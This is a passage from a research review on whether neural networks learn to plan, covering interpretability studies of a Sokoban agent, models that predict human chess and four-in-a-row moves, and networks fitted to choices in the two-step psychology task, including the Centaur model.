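The network's success rate also fell by only 3.5% when levels had seven boxes instead of the four it had seen in training. Guez and colleagues then made the trained network wait for up to ten steps before it could act. The board did not change during the wait, so the network gained only computing time, but it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. Extra time would not obviously help a network that had only stored a mapping from positions to actions.

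Guez and colleagues took these results as signs of planning because they defined planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to emulate a planner almost perfectly. Later researchers had to look inside the Sokoban network to find out whether it plans internally.

### Reading and changing the plans

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bush, Chung and colleagues, did this for a network of the same design. For each square on the board, the researchers trained probes to predict the direction from which the worker would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the worker would next push a box off it, if ever. Each probe used only the activations at that square, but predicted these directions far better than probes given the board itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected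 routes from boxes to targets.

The routes grew while the network was computing. Some extended forward from a box, others backward from a target, and several could grow at once. In some examples, the network began with a short route that a wall or another box made impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers gave the network five extra steps (15 ticks) at the start, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate. The network also began to benefit from extra time around the point in training when these plans became readable.

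To check that the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They added the probe's activation pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. The intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. They repeated the test with random patterns of similar size:

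| Layer | Worker's route changed | With random patterns | Box's route changed | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The box results are more impressive because the network had to push a box along a different route and still finish the level. But the researchers blocked the short route by adding the "never" pattern at every step. The results therefore show that the network uses these representations to act, but they are weaker evidence of how it compares the two routes. The evidence that the network evaluates and rejects plans consists mainly of individual examples.

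*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also found that a network of this kind represents complete plans, and that these representations affect its behaviour. The network's planning extended to levels larger than its original design could handle, which would be difficult to explain if it had only memorised layouts.

### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) gave a more detailed account. The activations in each layer form a stack of grids, called channels, with one number per square of the board. Many channels represent how strongly the network tends to move in a particular direction from each square, either soon or later on. For example, a plan to go down and then right appears as activity in a "down" channel on the first squares and in a "right" channel on the later ones.

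*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a later conference presentation of this work by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, explains how the network changes these plans. The network updates each square from its neighbours using small grids of learned weights called kernels. Suppose a box is at the left end of a corridor and its target is around a corner at the right end. Activity in the "right" channel spreads along the corridor square by square. When it reaches the wall, other kernels add a turn, and the route continues in the new direction. These kernels serve as a world model because they determine how a route can continue.

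If two directions are possible from the same square, their channels suppress each other until one dominates. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the directions, the network could no longer settle on a plan. If a route runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and weakens the earlier steps, so another route can replace it. Without that negative activity, the network behaved as if the wall weren't there.

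The network also sometimes walks in circles before moving any boxes, and half of these circles begin within the first four steps of a level. Each step slightly reduces its reward, but the extra ticks of computation help it solve more levels. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that it learned to walk in circles during training because this allowed more computation.

This is stronger evidence of search than the chess studies provide, because the researchers found competing routes, a way to reject those that fail and a way to select one. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimiser. Whether it qualifies depends on how strictly one applies Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires the system to represent the objective that guides its search. The competition between directions partly serves as an evaluation, but the researchers call it only "sort of"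 a value function. The network's plans also serve the task it was trained on, so they show no sign of a goal that conflicts with its training.

### The missing control

The Sokoban networks learned to plan from just a difficult task and a reward for solving it, so a network can learn to plan without predicting other agents. Probes show that these networks predict their own later moves, but their training included no other planner whose choices they had to forecast.

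Leela's network might therefore look ahead simply because chess requires it. Its design may also help, because the input for each square already lists the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. The heads that follow knight, bishop and rook moves might thus appear in almost any network of this kind.

Separating these explanations would require training the same chess network on players who do not plan, which none of the studies discussed here did. The players could be copies of a program that scores each legal move by a fixed formula, such as the value of the piece it captures plus the number of squares the moved piece can reach, and plays the highest-scoring one. The network would be trained on the same kinds of positions, but would learn to predict this program's moves, as Leela's network learns to predict a search. Maia-3 would not serve as the control because it learned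 from human games, and people plan at least some of the time.

If the new network also carried information back from the squares of later moves, predicting planners could not be the reason. If it did not, the human-modelling argument would be stronger, though the difference might also arise because a simple formula is easier to learn than a search. A fair comparison would need a formula complicated enough to make the two prediction tasks about equally hard. It would also need new test positions, because a network that predicts a player with no foresight would fail most of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles.

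Sokoban offers an easier experiment in the other direction. Guez and colleagues also trained their networks to imitate an expert's moves, and the larger network again did better than the smaller one on new levels, measured by how accurately each predicted the expert. Applying Bush and colleagues' probes and interventions to such an imitator would show whether learning from an expert's choices produces the same internal plans as learning from reward.

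## Networks trained on human games

Most of the planners discussed so far were programs. People plan too, but they look less far ahead, overlook things and have habits that chess engines don't share. Websites and apps have recorded many millions of human games, so researchers can train a network to predict people's moves, then test whether adding an explicit search improves the predictions. If it does, the network's output lacked something that the search provides. If it doesn't, the network may already do the equivalent of a search, or people's moves may be predictable without one.

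### How far ahead people plan

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) measured human planning using a game called four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The rules are easy to learn, but there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which the game is still going.

The researchers' model of a human player chooses moves by searching. It first scores a position by counting patterns, such as unfinished lines of pieces, and adding up their weights. It then explores the most promising line of play. Suppose Black has two candidate moves, initially valued at 2.3 and 1.8. The model explores the better one first and finds a reply by White that lowers its value to 0.3. The other move is now the best, so the model explores that one next. To imitate human error, the model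 also abandons lines that look poor, adds random noise to its scores and sometimes overlooks a pattern.

The researchers fitted this model separately to some of each player's moves, for 40 players, and it predicted 40.8% of their other moves. They compared it with 22 alternatives and found that the model needed the tree search to predict people's choices well. The squares it visited during its search resembled the squares players looked at, with an average correlation of 0.54, and its search trees helped to predict how long players took to move, although it had not been fitted to either kind of data.

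In another experiment, 30 people practised over five sessions and gained 90 Elo points on average. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. The players' judgement of individual patterns did not improve. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game, estimated planning depth also rose with experience.

"Planning depth" here means the length of the best line in the fitted model's search tree, so it is inferred from people's choices. The estimates of four to six moves are higher than players themselves report, and the researchers say people probably plan the later moves only loosely. But the estimates rose when players had more time per move, as expected if they measure thinking.

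### A network against a search model

Some of the same researchers then trained 25 feedforward neural networks on 10,874,547 games from the mobile version. Over 1.2 million people had played these games, always against a program that ran the search model. The networks had between 5 and 80 hidden layers, and the researchers increased their size until the predictions stopped improving much. Each network received only the current board as input.

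The best network predicted 41.71% of moves, compared with 34.88% for the search model, which was fitted once to the whole population. The network also had a lower, and therefore better, *negative log-likelihood*, the average of −log p, where p is the probability a predictor gave to the move the person made. The network scored 1.87 and the search model 2.17, which correspond to typical probabilities of 15.4% and 11.4%.

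To find out what the search model was missing, the researchers looked at the positions where its predictions differed most from the network's. Some differences had little to do with planning. For example, many people open in the upper left corner, although there is no strategic reason to. More importantly, the search model often failed to block an opponent's immediate win. It scored attacking moves elsewhere so highly that it discarded the blocking move before exploring it. The researchers added a weight for the opponent's immediate threats, which kept the blocking moves in the search. Together with a small correction for corner openings, this reduced the negative log-likelihood by 0.031, about a tenth of the 0.300 gap.

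The network's win does not show that it predicts without searching, because the two predictors differ in many ways besides search. The search model uses a short list of patterns that people chose, while the network could learn any pattern in the data. A network that searched in the same way but evaluated positions better would also have won. In the case of the failure to block, the researchers improved the search model by fixing its evaluation and left the search in place.

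The result is not evidence that the network searches, either. The network matched how often people create or block threats, but it could do this by recognising three pieces in a line. The researchers compared the two predictors' outputs and did not look inside the network.

A later transformer improved the predictions by using more information about the player. *Learning how Humans Learn to Play Board Games with GPT-4IAR* reports preliminary results from a similar set of about 10 million games. The transformer predicted about 41% of moves when given one turn at a time, about as many as the feedforward network. Its best result was 48.08%, when it also received the player's earlier boards, moves and reaction times. The longest histories covered 93 turns, or about a dozen games.

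This gain of 6 to 7 percentage points is about as large as the gap between the search model and the feedforward network. Earlier games probably help because they show the player's skill and habits. A large improvement in predicting people therefore need not come from planning.

The transformer also predicted better when its training gave a small weight to predicting the next board. That board includes the opponent's reply, so the transformer was partly learning to predict its opponent, a program that searches. The transformer's developers suggest this may have helped it model the opponent, but they did not test whether it had learned anything like the opponent's search.

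### From Maia to Maia-3

The Maia networks are the best-known predictors of human chess moves. The original Maia was a set of networks, each trained on games by players within a narrow range of ratings. Maia-2 replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) introduced Maia-3, a transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, as Leela's network does. All three predict a move without running a search.

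Their main competitor is Allie, introduced in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024). Allie learned from records of human games and can use its predictions to guide a search. Monroe and colleagues compared these systems on 884,049 positions from fast games on Lichess. They excluded the first ten moves of each game, which are easy to memorise, and positions reached after a player ran short of time.

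| Predictor | Parameters | Uses earlier moves or positions | Search | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (network closest to the player's rating) | 92 million | no | no | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | no | no | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 million | yes | no | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | yes | yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | yes | no | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | yes | no | 56.6% |
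| Maia-3, large | 79 million | yes | no | 57.1% |

Part of the progress came from giving the network earlier positions as well as the current one. The small Maia-3 predicted 54.0% of moves from the current position alone and 55.4% when it also received the previous seven. People carry on with plans they have already started, while a perfect player would have almost no use for this history. The history helped most in predicting the moves of weaker players.

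Making the network larger improved its predictions most for strong players. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weak players are erratic, so accuracy on their moves levels off at around 50% however good the network is. Strong players are more consistent, but they choose moves for more sophisticated reasons, which leaves more for a better network to learn.

This does not necessarily mean that larger networks look further ahead, because all the Maia-3 networks have eight layers and the larger ones are only wider. A wider network can process more patterns, or perhaps more candidate moves, at once, but it has no extra layers in which to follow a line of play further.

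### Adding a search that stays close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, directly tested whether search improves a predictor of human moves. They combined the original Maia networks with the kind of Monte Carlo tree search that Leela uses. Maia supplied the move probabilities and position evaluations. The larger the constant c, the more weight the search gives to the moves Maia predicts people will play, relative to its own estimates of which move is best.

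They ran 50 rounds of search for each position and counted how often the most-visited move was the one the person had played. They did the same in Go, with a network trained on professional games. Each figure below is a percentage of moves predicted, with a standard error of about 0.1.

| Players predicted | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
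| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

Search improved the predictions when it stayed close to human play and worsened them when it strayed too far. This may explain why earlier researchers, who used a standard engine's settings, found that search worsened Maia's predictions. The best setting improved accuracy by 0.2 points for the weakest chess players and 1.1 points for the strongest. We would expect this if stronger players calculate more, as they seem to in four-in-a-row.

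The search therefore supplied some information about people's moves that Maia's output lacked, so Maia did not fully replicate even this short search. But adding the search produced only about one extra correct prediction in every 90 moves for the strongest group, and one in 500 for the weakest. A predictor can evidently do almost as well without the search, either because the network does something like search internally or because most human moves don't require it.

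### The penalty for leaving human play

In Diplomacy, a board game about war and alliances, seven players write their orders at the same time. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search doesn't work there, so Jacob and colleagues designed a different search with an explicit penalty for unlike-human choices. It tries to maximise

U(π) = u(π) − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the set of probabilities with which the search chooses each action, u(π) is its expected reward, and τ is the set of probabilities from a network trained to imitate people. D is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far π departs from τ:

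D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) × log[π(a) / τ(a)]

D is zero if the search chooses exactly as the imitation network does, and large if the search favours actions that people hardly ever take. λ sets how much D counts. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best compromise gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ).

Suppose the imitation network expects a player to attack with a probability of 80% and to defend with a probability of 20%. Attacking has an expected reward of 0.5 and defending has an expected reward of 0.6. The penalty then has the following effect:

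| λ | Probability of attacking | Probability of defending |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely large | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 78% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.01 | less than 0.1% | more than 99.9% |

Tree search in chess and Go has a similar effect, with c helping to set the strength of the penalty.

In Diplomacy games without messages between players, search with no penalty played well but predicted people's orders poorly. With the penalty's weight, λ, at 0.1, search predicted those orders about as accurately as the imitation network did, and it scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that network as the network itself did. With λ at 0.001, search scored higher and predicted people's orders better than it did with no penalty.

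Search improved the predictions in chess and Go but not in Diplomacy, possibly because it looked only one turn ahead there. A good plan can also be a poor predictor of people's choices. Two programs that had learned Diplomacy through reinforcement learning predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of people's actions. A predictor needs to know which actions people consider, and in these experiments the imitation network supplied this knowledge.

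### Matching a player's strength

Allie predicts how long a person would think about a move and searches longer when the predicted time is longer. In the comparison above, this raised its accuracy only slightly, from 55.7% to 55.9%.

The search affected Allie's strength much more. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* reports that in online games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, Allie's strength differed from its opponents' by an average of only 49 Elo points. The gap was much larger when Allie used no search or a standard tree search.

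A small change in accuracy can accompany a large change in playing strength because a few moves often decide a game. If a predictor makes one extra blunder in a 40-move game, its accuracy falls by at most 2.5 percentage points, but it may lose the game as a result. Jacob and colleagues noted that the Maia network trained on games by players rated around 1900 played hundreds of Elo points below them.

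Maia-3 predicts moves better without search than Allie does with it, so better training and design can improve prediction more than adding search, at least for typical players. But the two systems differ too much for this comparison to show whether Maia-3 has learned to do some of the search itself.

Search still substantially improves predictions of the best players' moves. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combines the medium-sized Maia-3 with Stockfish. Stockfish evaluates the 16 moves Maia-3 rates most likely, and a small additional network uses both sets of scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. In fast games by people rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%.

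Carlson compared versions trained on the same games with and without Stockfish's evaluations, and attributed the improvement above 2800 to the evaluations rather than to extra training data. But only the small additional network learned from these games, while Maia-3 stayed fixed, so retraining Maia-3 on them might have closed some of the gap without any search. Carlson did not use Stockfish's evaluations for fast games below 2800, so the small gains there do not show whether search would help.

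Some of the "people" may also have been engines. Known computer accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made up between 76% and 98% of the data above a 3000 rating before Carlson removed them. If any remained, Stockfish would help predict their moves. The improvement was greatest where Maia-3's top-ranked move had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it, which Carlson takes as a sign of human calculation. That is plausible, but a player secretly using an engine would avoid the same moves.

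If the result holds up, training Maia-3 to predict strong planners has not made it plan as well as they do. Its predictions fall furthest short of the best possible accuracy for the players whose moves depend most on calculation.

### How a network predicts a blunder

A network could predict a beginner's blunder in two ways. It might process the position less thoroughly and fail to represent the threat that the beginner misses. Or it might represent the threat and predict that the beginner will miss it.

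Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, tested these possibilities in Maia-2. They collected over a million positions in which the network predicts a blunder when given low player ratings and the best move when given high ones. They then trained probes to detect 172 facts about the board, such as whether the opponent is threatening a particular piece.

The probes were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. Maia-2 represented the threats about as well when predicting a beginner's blunder as when predicting an expert's best move.

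The researchers next retrained only the output layer, which contains 8.2% of the network's parameters and turns its final activations into moves. In the lowest range of ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8% on positions outside the training set. In a separate experiment, they strengthened activation patterns associated with the relevant threats without changing the output layer. This raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they strengthened random patterns.

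These results favour the second explanation, that the network represents the threat but predicts that the beginner will miss it. They also bear on Krueger's worry that an imitator might learn human abilities without human limits. Maia-2 reproduces the limits, but a small change to the network can remove much of their effect. This is less surprising given that Maia-2 also learned from strong players and already found the best move in every selected position when given a high rating. A network trained only on beginners' games might have much less skill to recover.

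The 172 facts describe the current board, so neither experiment shows whether Maia-2 represents future moves. Detecting that a knight is under attack doesn't require working out what will happen after it moves.

### Does a higher rating make Maia-3 look further ahead?

Maia-3 also takes a rating as input, so researchers can make it predict weaker or stronger players without changing its parameters. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) uses this to investigate which layers matter at different skill levels in the medium-sized network, which has eight layers with 16 attention heads each.

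Most of the experiments used *forks*, in this case single moves that attack the king and the queen at once. The opponent has to save the king, so the queen is lost on the next turn. For each position, Litman set the rating to every hundred points from 700 to 2500. At each rating, he removed the 128 heads one at a time and measured how much the network's score for the fork changed. He then calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered, weighting each by the size of its effect:

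average depth = Σ (layer number × effect) / Σ effect

Suppose only three heads matter. At a low rating, a head in layer 2 has an effect of 0.6, and heads in layers 5 and 7 have effects of 0.1 each. The average depth, weighted by effect, is 2.4 / 0.8 = 3.0. If the effects in layers 5 and 7 grow to 0.5 each at a high rating, the average depth rises to 7.2 / 1.6 = 4.5, even though the effect in layer 2 is unchanged.

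Litman found a pattern of this kind. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the average depth rose by 0.52 layers for forks by pawns and rooks, 0.55 for bishops and 0.88 for knights. It increased at every step, even in positions where the fork was the network's preferred move at every rating. One head in an early layer had a roughly constant effect throughout. For knight forks, the effects of two heads in later layers grew four to eight times larger, and together they made up 30% of the total at 2500. One of these two heads connects squares that are a knight's move apart.

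Litman also used the logit lens, which removes nothing from the network, to find the layer at which the fork reached 75% of its final score. That layer, too, came later as the rating rose.

Predicting a stronger player therefore relies more on later layers. Litman notes that this resembles the finding that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise. But a later layer does not necessarily represent a later move in the game, and several of his other results are evidence against interpreting the shift as deeper planning.

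The shift was not specific to good moves or to tactics. Blunders shifted by 0.21 to 0.32 of a layer, even though the network gave them lower probabilities at higher ratings. Quiet moves that attacked and captured nothing also shifted. For knight forks, more than half of the total shift happened between ratings of 700 and 1100, well below expert level.

Litman also measured the shift for solutions to different kinds of chess puzzles and subtracted the shift for the network's best other move in the same position. If the remaining shift reflected how far the network looks ahead, it should grow with the solution's length.

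| Solution | Extra shift, in layers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| Checkmate in one move | 0.15 | 0.11 to 0.20 |
| Checkmate in two moves | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| Checkmate in three moves | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| Sacrifice | 0.01 | −0.04 to 0.06 |

The intervals for the three kinds of checkmate overlap, and the longer ones did not shift more than the shortest. Sacrifices showed no detectable extra shift in Maia-3, which is even harder to reconcile with deeper planning. A sacrifice makes sense only because of the moves that follow it, and sacrifices gave the strongest evidence of look-ahead in Leela's network. The shift seems to depend more on the kind of pattern on the board than on the number of moves ahead.

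This doesn't show that Maia-3 never looks ahead. It may fail to find many of the longer checkmates, in which case its activations might not represent the later moves at any rating. Removing one head at a time can also miss a head's contribution if another head can perform the same function. Average depth is the wrong measure of look-ahead, because a network could use its later layers to recognise complicated patterns in the current position.

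A better test would adapt Jenner and colleagues' experiment on Leela. It would use positions where the best first move works only because of what the same player does next, and where Maia-3 predicts that first move at a rating of 2500 but not at 700. Researchers could patch activations from the 2500 run into the 700 run, one square at a time. Both runs would use the same board, so only the rating would differ.

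Suppose patching the square where the player's next move lands made the network switch to the winning move, and patching other squares had little effect. The higher rating would then be adding information about a future move. Repeating the test with longer solutions would show whether more distant moves start to matter as the rating rises. If they did not, the later layers would probably be doing something other than looking further ahead.

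Researchers could use four-in-a-row to compare a network's look-ahead with people's. They could train the network on human games with each player's rating as an input, then find the most distant future move that affects its prediction at each rating. Van Opheusden and colleagues' search model separately estimates how far ahead players of each strength plan.

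## Networks trained on choices in psychology experiments

It is hard to tell from a chess player's moves how far ahead he looked. Psychologists use much smaller tasks in which planning and habit should lead to different choices. Researchers have trained networks to predict what people and animals do in these tasks. The *two-step task* is one of the most widely used.

### One trial of the two-step task

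In a common version, a player chooses between rockets A and B. Rocket A flies to planet 1 on 70% of trips and to planet 2 on 30%, and rocket B does the reverse. On each planet, the player chooses between two aliens and may receive treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning.

Suppose the player takes rocket A, lands on planet 2 by the rare route and finds treasure. A *model-free* player repeats actions that led to a reward, so they favour A again. A *model-based* player considers where each action leads. Planet 2 now looks better and rocket B usually goes there, so they favour B.

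To put numbers on this, suppose that both rockets and both planets start with a value of 0.5, and that a reward moves a value 40% of the way to 1. (For simplicity, each planet has a single value here.) A model-free player raises the value of A to 0.7 and leaves B at 0.5. A model-based player raises the value of planet 2 to 0.7, then averages over each rocket's destinations:

value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

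value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

This is planning, but it is only one step deep.

Planning also brings almost no extra reward in the two-step task. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) simulated a model-free player and a model-based player, each with the best possible settings. The model-free player won a reward on 55.8% of trials and the model-based player on 55.7%, compared with 50% for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) also found no benefit from planning in simulations of this task. People still seem to plan when they do it. Akam and colleagues consider the evidence strong that people who know how the task works use model-based choice, possibly mixed with model-free choice. A network that predicts these people's choices is therefore predicting the behavior of planners, at least in part.

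### What a few running numbers can do

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained very small networks to predict the choices of individual animals and people. After each trial, the network receives the subject's last action, the state it led to (the planet, in the human version) and the reward. It uses these to update a few running variables, one per unit, and gives a probability for each possible next action. Psychologists' models work the same way, except that a researcher writes the update rule.

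The rats and mice did a simpler two-step task with only one action available in each second state. Networks with one or two units usually predicted their choices best, and larger ones did no better. On trials not used in training, every network outperformed all the classical models with the same number of running variables. Part of this advantage comes from flexibility, since a network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters and a classical model has 2 to 10.

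Ji-An and colleagues also trained networks on the choices of simulated agents, whose methods they knew. The best network predicted these choices as accurately as the model that had generated them, and it needed the same number of running variables.

A little algebra shows why a planner on this task needs so few. Let p be the probability of the common route, and let V₁ and V₂ be the current values of the two states. A model-based agent values A at pV₁ + (1 − p)V₂ and B at (1 − p)V₁ + pV₂. Subtracting gives

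value of A − value of B = (2p − 1) × (V₁ − V₂)

With p at 0.7, the difference is 0.4 × (V₁ − V₂). In the example above, this is 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.08, the same as 0.56 − 0.64. As long as p stays fixed, the planner's preference depends only on the difference between the two state values. A network can store both values, update the one for the state just visited, and convert the difference directly into a probability of choosing A. If the planner assumes that anything that raises one state's value lowers the other's by the same amount, the network needs to store only one number. In both cases, the network could match the planner's choices without computing a separate value for each action.

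This works because the task is so shallow. If a player made ten choices in a row, with two options each time, and every path ended at its own drifting reward, a predictor would have to track 1,024 rewards and find the best one. We can therefore infer little from the result about predicting players of chess or four-in-a-row, where van Opheusden and colleagues found that their model of human play needed a tree search.

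### What the fitted networks compute

The networks fitted to rats matched neither model-free nor model-based choice. Ji-An and colleagues measured how each kind of trial affected a network's preference by calculating where the preference would settle if that trial kept repeating. After a reward reached by the common route, it settled firmly on the action just taken, as both strategies predict. After a reward reached by the rare route, it settled close to indifference, whereas model-free choice would repeat the action and model-based choice would switch.

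None of the classical models showed this effect, not even the one that mixed the two strategies. Ji-An and colleagues found it in several rats and mice, and it was stronger in animals that earned more rewards. The networks therefore captured a real way in which the animals updated their preferences, rather than a longer plan.

Predicting human choices took larger networks. Networks with 5 to 20 units predicted best across the three human tasks, although even those with two to four units outperformed classical models of the same size. The human two-step task has three choice points and six actions, so part of the increase in size probably comes from having more values to track. Each of the 1,961 people who did the original two-step task made too few choices to train a network from scratch, so the researchers first trained a large network on everyone's choices, then trained a small network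 for each person to reproduce the large network's probabilities.

Planning also accounts for little of what can be predicted about people's choices on the two-step task. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) had a language model write and revise formulas for human choices, keeping those that predicted best. They scored the formulas with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises poor predictions and extra parameters, so lower is better. On people held out from the search, a simple model-free formula scored 257.9. Adding planning, by mixing in model-based choice, lowered the score only to 255.2, while the new formulas scored about 221. Some of the new formulas may also include planning, and the two older formulas were simplified versions. Even so, a network could predict people on this task much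 better than the standard models do without being any better at planning.

### Habits that look like planning

Akam and colleagues showed that an agent can produce the usual signature of planning on the two-step task by following a habit. Their simplest example, the *reward-as-cue* agent, uses the state it reached and whether it was rewarded on one trial as a cue for its choice on the next. Through trial and error, it learns four rules: choose A after a reward in state 1 or no reward in state 2, and choose B after a reward in state 2 or no reward in state 1. The table shows which action each strategy favours after a trial in which the agent chose A.

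| Result of choosing A | Model-free | Model-based | Reward-as-cue habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 (common), reward | A | A | A |
| State 1 (common), no reward | B | B | B |
| State 2 (rare), reward | A | B | B |
| State 2 (rare), no reward | B | A | A |

The habit matches the planner in every row, but it doesn't use information about where A and B lead. The two differ over longer runs of trials, because the habit depends only on the last trial, while a planner's values also reflect earlier rewards.

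A more sophisticated habit removes this difference. Akam and colleagues' *latent-state* agent assumes that one of the two states is currently better and uses all the rewards so far to estimate which. It then follows a fixed rule of choosing A if state 1 is probably better and B if state 2 is. In a simplified task with larger differences between good and bad options, it earned about as much as the planner and responded to past trials in much the same way. Its behaviour also closely resembled planning on the original task, where the reward-as-cue habit showed the signature only weakly.

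The researchers could still distinguish the two agents by fitting a model of each to the choices and comparing the fits. This worked because the agents learn from rewards by different rules. It could not distinguish the planner from a habitual agent that learned the values of the two states exactly as the planner does, then favoured A by the amount that state 1's value exceeded the other state's. By the algebra above, those two agents would make identical choices as long as the routes stayed the same.

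Researchers can distinguish planning from the habit by changing the routes. If they tell a player that the rockets have swapped destinations, a planner can switch at once, while the habit would continue until its rule changed. One version of the task for mice occasionally swaps the common and rare routes without warning, partly to prevent habits of this kind. Ji-An and colleagues found that four-unit networks predicted the mice best in this version. Even here, a predictor could keep a running value for each state and a running estimate of where A usually leads, then combine them with the same formula.

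An older test changes the value of the reward. Researchers train an animal to press two levers, each of which produces a different flavour of food. They then make one flavour unpleasant, for instance by pairing it with illness away from the levers, and offer both levers again without giving any food. An animal that knows what each lever produces avoids the one for the unpleasant flavour. An animal acting on a model-free habit does not, because pressing that lever has always been rewarded. Akam and colleagues report that animals often pass this test early in training and can fail it after a great deal of practice. If a predictor is trained only on well-practised animals, its training data might therefore contain very little planning.

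The same confusion can arise with artificial agents. Earlier researchers concluded that a network trained to earn rewards on the two-step task had learned to make model-based choices. Ji-An and colleagues trained a network of this kind and examined how each trial changed its preferences. The changes looked much more like those of an agent that infers which state is currently better.

### Centaur

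In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a single model, called Centaur, on many experiments at once instead of training a separate network for each person. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments written out as text. The collection contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained the model only to predict people's responses, and they kept its original parameters fixed while adjusting a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

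They tested Centaur on people and experiments that it had not seen in training. The scores are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets instead of rockets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Repeated choice among three uncertain options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
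| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | not tested |

On the magic-carpet version of the two-step task, these scores mean that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 60% to the choice a person made, compared with 53% for Llama and 54% for the psychologists' model. Centaur's training data included the rocket story but not the carpets, so it had not simply learned to associate particular words with choices, although it had already seen the structure of the task.

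The psychologists' models were also at a disadvantage because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone. Their two-step model therefore assumed the same mixture of planning and habit for each new person. Centaur receives the person's earlier choices as text and can adjust to that person's habits as the session goes on. Earlier games similarly helped to predict four-in-a-row players, again without requiring any planning.

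Binz and colleagues also had Centaur do the two-step task itself, feeding its own choices back to it. Some runs looked model-free, some model-based and some mixed, in roughly the proportions found in people. This is a harder test than predicting one choice at a time, because small errors can accumulate. But as Akam and colleagues showed, a habit can also look model-based, so the runs don't show that Centaur plans.

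In another experiment, the researchers used Centaur to improve a simpler formula for predicting people's choices. People chose between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not, then revised the formula to cover them. The final version combined two rules of thumb, counting the positive ratings and giving more weight to the more reliable experts. It fitted people's choices as well as Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters. This task requires almost no planning, so the result cannot show what Centaur does when planning would help.

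### Does Centaur choose as people do?

Binz and colleagues call Centaur a "foundation model of human cognition", and they offer two kinds of evidence that it resembles people in more than its choices. Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helps to predict how long people take to make it. Its activations also predicted brain activity better than Llama's did in scans of 94 people doing the two-step task.

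*TAMING THE CENTAUR(S) WITH LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito et al., 2026) argues that neither result shows a human-like mechanism. Centaur's uncertainty is calculated from its predicted choice probabilities, so it adds no separate evidence about how the model reaches a decision. Its activations may resemble brain activity because both reflect the same events in the task. Like any probe result, this match does not show how the network uses the information. Centaur was also trained to match human choices, so it should match them well whatever its mechanism.

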